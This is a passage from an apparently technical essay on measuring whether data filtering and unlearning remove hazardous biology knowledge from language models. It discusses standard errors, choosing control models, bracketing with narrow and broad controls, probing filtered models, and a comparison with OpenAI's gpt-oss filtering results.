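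| Models compared | Test | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap | Gap ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak filters | Multiple choice | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Strong and weak filters | Cloze | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| No filter and strong filter | Multiple choice | 7.6 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| No filter and strong filter | Cloze | 11.9 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| No filter and weak filter | Multiple choice | 9.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
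| No filter and weak filter | Cloze | 9.6 | 2.0 | 4.8 |

Researchers usually treat a gap as real only if the last number is at least 2. The gaps between the filtered models and the unfiltered model are real, but the gaps between the two filtered models may be noise.

This calculation treats the models' answers as unrelated, although both models answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question is usually more sensitive. If one filtered model was right and the other wrong on a fifth of the cloze questions, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.4 points. The gap would then be about 1.7 standard errors, still short of 2. Anyone can make this comparison with the released models.

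The two filtered models that used the classifier in annealing scored lower on multiple choice and higher on cloze than the two that didn't. The biology documents that the classifier cleared may have taught the models a few relevant facts, which would explain the higher cloze scores but not the lower multiple-choice scores. With only four filtered models, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

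Random variation in training adds uncertainty that more test questions can't reduce. The strong and weak models appear to share a pretraining run, since EleutherAI lists the same MMLU score for both before annealing. Two controls trained separately from the start would probably differ more.

### A verdict that depends on the control

Suppose a developer applies an unlearning method to the unfiltered model, and the resulting model scores 35% on multiple choice and 26% on cloze. Under a simple rule, the method succeeds if the model scores no higher than the control.

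| Test | Unlearned model | Verdict with the strong-filter control | Verdict with the weak-filter control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 35% | Success (control scores 35.37%) | Failure (control scores 33.99%) |
| Cloze | 26% | Failure (control scores 24.44%) | Success (control scores 26.77%) |

On the cloze test, the model appears knowledgeable compared with the strong-filter control and ignorant compared with the weak-filter control. On the multiple-choice test, both results are reversed. A developer who chose the control after seeing the scores could report whichever result was more convenient.

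One problem is that the rule ignores sampling error. A score of 26% is 1.6 points above the strong-filter control, but the standard error of that difference is 1.9 points, so the test can't distinguish the model from either control. The cloze test would need about 6,200 questions, nearly six times as many as it has, for a gap of this size to be twice its standard error.

The choice of control still matters after allowing for error. An unlearned model that scored 30% would be 2.9 standard errors above the strong-filter control but only 1.7 above the weak-filter one. A researcher using the strong-filter control would report leftover knowledge, while one using the weak-filter control would call the result inconclusive.

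### Using two controls as a bracket

When the target's boundary is disputed, researchers could train two controls: a narrow one that withholds only the text almost everyone counts as part of the target, and a broad one that withholds everything someone could reasonably include. If an unlearned model scores clearly above the narrow control, it has kept target knowledge under any definition in that range. If it scores between the two, whether it has kept target knowledge depends on the definition. A score at or below the broad control's is consistent with having lost the capability under all of the definitions, although a model that refuses to answer or is generally damaged could also score that low.

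The bracket is valid only if a control with an intermediate boundary would score between the other two, which is plausible but not guaranteed. A model's capacity is limited, so withholding more harmless text could leave more capacity for target text that the filter missed. Removing any one of several minimal sets of text may also eliminate a skill, and two controls that lack different sets can't be ordered from narrow to broad.

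Each control should also have several training runs. If chance in training typically moves a score by 1.5 points, the gap between two single runs will typically vary by about 2.1 points. Averaging three runs of each control reduces this to about 1.2. O'Brien and colleagues used about 15,600 GPU-hours to train one of their models, or five days on 128 GPUs, so training two controls three times each would take a month on the same cluster. Repeating only the annealing stage would take about a tenth of the compute, but it would miss any variation that arises in pretraining.

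Publishing the boundary would help other researchers interpret the verdict. They need the written rule, the scorer, the unit of removal, the threshold and a description of the replacement data. If developers publish these before they test the unlearned model, they can't later pick the control that suits them. A list of the withheld documents would be more informative, but it could show an attacker what to read, so an outside body might have to check it in private.

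A bracket may be too wide to support a conclusion. In the earlier invented example of a 100-question virology test, the ordinary model scored 80, the narrow control 47 and the broad control 25. The bracket between the two controls covers 22 of the 55 points separating the ordinary model from the broad control. Many unlearned models would fall inside it, and their developers would have trained two controls and learned only that the answer depends on the definition.

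Sorting the questions by the knowledge they require can often narrow the bracket between the two controls' scores. In that example, 40 questions could be answered from general virology, and 60 required facts that belong to the target under both definitions. Both controls can only guess on those 60, so each is expected to get about 15 right and there is no gap between them. Unlearned models A and B each scored 47 on the whole test, but A would get 15 of those 60 right and B would get 37. The researcher could then conclude that B still had target knowledge without deciding whether general virology counts as part of the target.

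The controls can help with the sorting. If the narrow controls usually answer a question correctly and the broad ones don't, the answer probably depends on the disputed text. This also requires several training runs, because a single model that guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time.

Researchers can also look for a measure on which the controls give similar results, such as the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover the lost ability. In the Wikipedia experiment, the controls needed 85 and 92 million tokens, which was close enough to settle the verdict on RMU. No measurement can settle a disagreement about whether a model should know general virology at all, but the people who have to decide can still use the range between the controls to see how much of the score depends on their decision.

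### What a filtered model can still recognise

Even a broad control retains some information about the target. Rathi and Radford tested whether models trained on filtered data still distinguished medical tokens from non-medical ones. They fitted a linear probe to each model's internal activity, using about two million labelled tokens. The probes did only slightly worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew.

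The filtered models did poorly at distinguishing one medical field from another. Rathi and Radford tested this by fitting probes to separate neurology text from infectious disease text, both taken from medRxiv, a site for medical papers not yet peer reviewed. They suggest that a filtered model distinguishes the kinds of text it has trained on from the kinds it hasn't. It can therefore recognise medicine as a whole, but it struggles to tell the two fields apart because both are unfamiliar. This would also explain why the models with tokens removed learned so easily to refuse medical questions.

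A probe's ability to pick out medical text in an unlearned model is weak evidence of leftover medical knowledge, since a probe can do the same in a control. Gao and colleagues found a similar result with image classifiers that had never trained on the class in question. A probe for medical fields is more informative, because if it works much better on the unlearned model than on the control, the unlearned model has probably kept some medical knowledge.

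The boundary also affects this test. Suppose a control's boundary covered infectious disease but not neurology. If Rathi and Radford's explanation is correct, the control could probably separate the two fields easily, because only one would be unfamiliar. A researcher who didn't know the boundary might mistake this ability for knowledge of infectious disease.

### Why OpenAI's result looks different

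The positive results of O'Brien and colleagues, and of Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, seem to conflict with a negative result from OpenAI on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters. O'Brien has said that the results are difficult to reconcile. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, especially text containing hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content that it had built for GPT-4o. The model card's account of pretraining doesn't give the amount of text removed.

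Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. To see whether this had lowered gpt-oss's ability, they compared it with o4-mini, another OpenAI model, whose biology data the company had not reduced in the same way. The two models scored about the same on general science and mathematics tests. Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing dangerous questions and expected o4-mini to do better on biology. It did about equally well, and they concluded that the filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

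O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document about a target, which is very different from halving a dataset. If the halving drops documents at random, a fact stated in ten of them has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of disappearing completely. A fact that appears 5,000 times would still appear about 2,500 times, well above the roughly 1,000 exposures at which accuracy levelled off in the experiment with invented facts. So gpt-oss isn't a never-exposed control for biology, and its result is little evidence of what such a control would score.

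OpenAI's comparison may not have tested the filters. The filters date from GPT-4o, so o4-mini's data may have passed through them too. Both models would then lack the same documents and differ only in the halving. Wallace and colleagues suggest that training gpt-oss on the removed documents might make it more capable. They are less worried about extra biology text in general, because the models' similar scores suggest that an attacker may gain little from it quickly. These views are compatible if the halved datasets were highly repetitive and the filtered documents contained information that was hard to find elsewhere.

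The two groups also used different comparisons and tests. O'Brien and colleagues compared matched models, while OpenAI compared two separately developed products. OpenAI matched these products partly on GPQA, a general test that includes biology questions, so the matching could hide a small part of the effect. Unlike WMDP-Bio, OpenAI's biology tests also required models to find mistakes in laboratory procedures and work out why an experiment had failed. A model might do part of this by reasoning from general biology.

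Training a matched pair of models at OpenAI's scale would take a lot of compute, since gpt-oss-120b alone took 2.1 million GPU-hours, about 134 times as many as one of O'Brien and colleagues' models. Researchers could instead train several models of the smaller size, keeping none, a tenth, half or all of the text that the filter flags. If the model trained with half of that text scored close to the unfiltered one, the amount of text removed could explain most of the disagreement between the laboratories.
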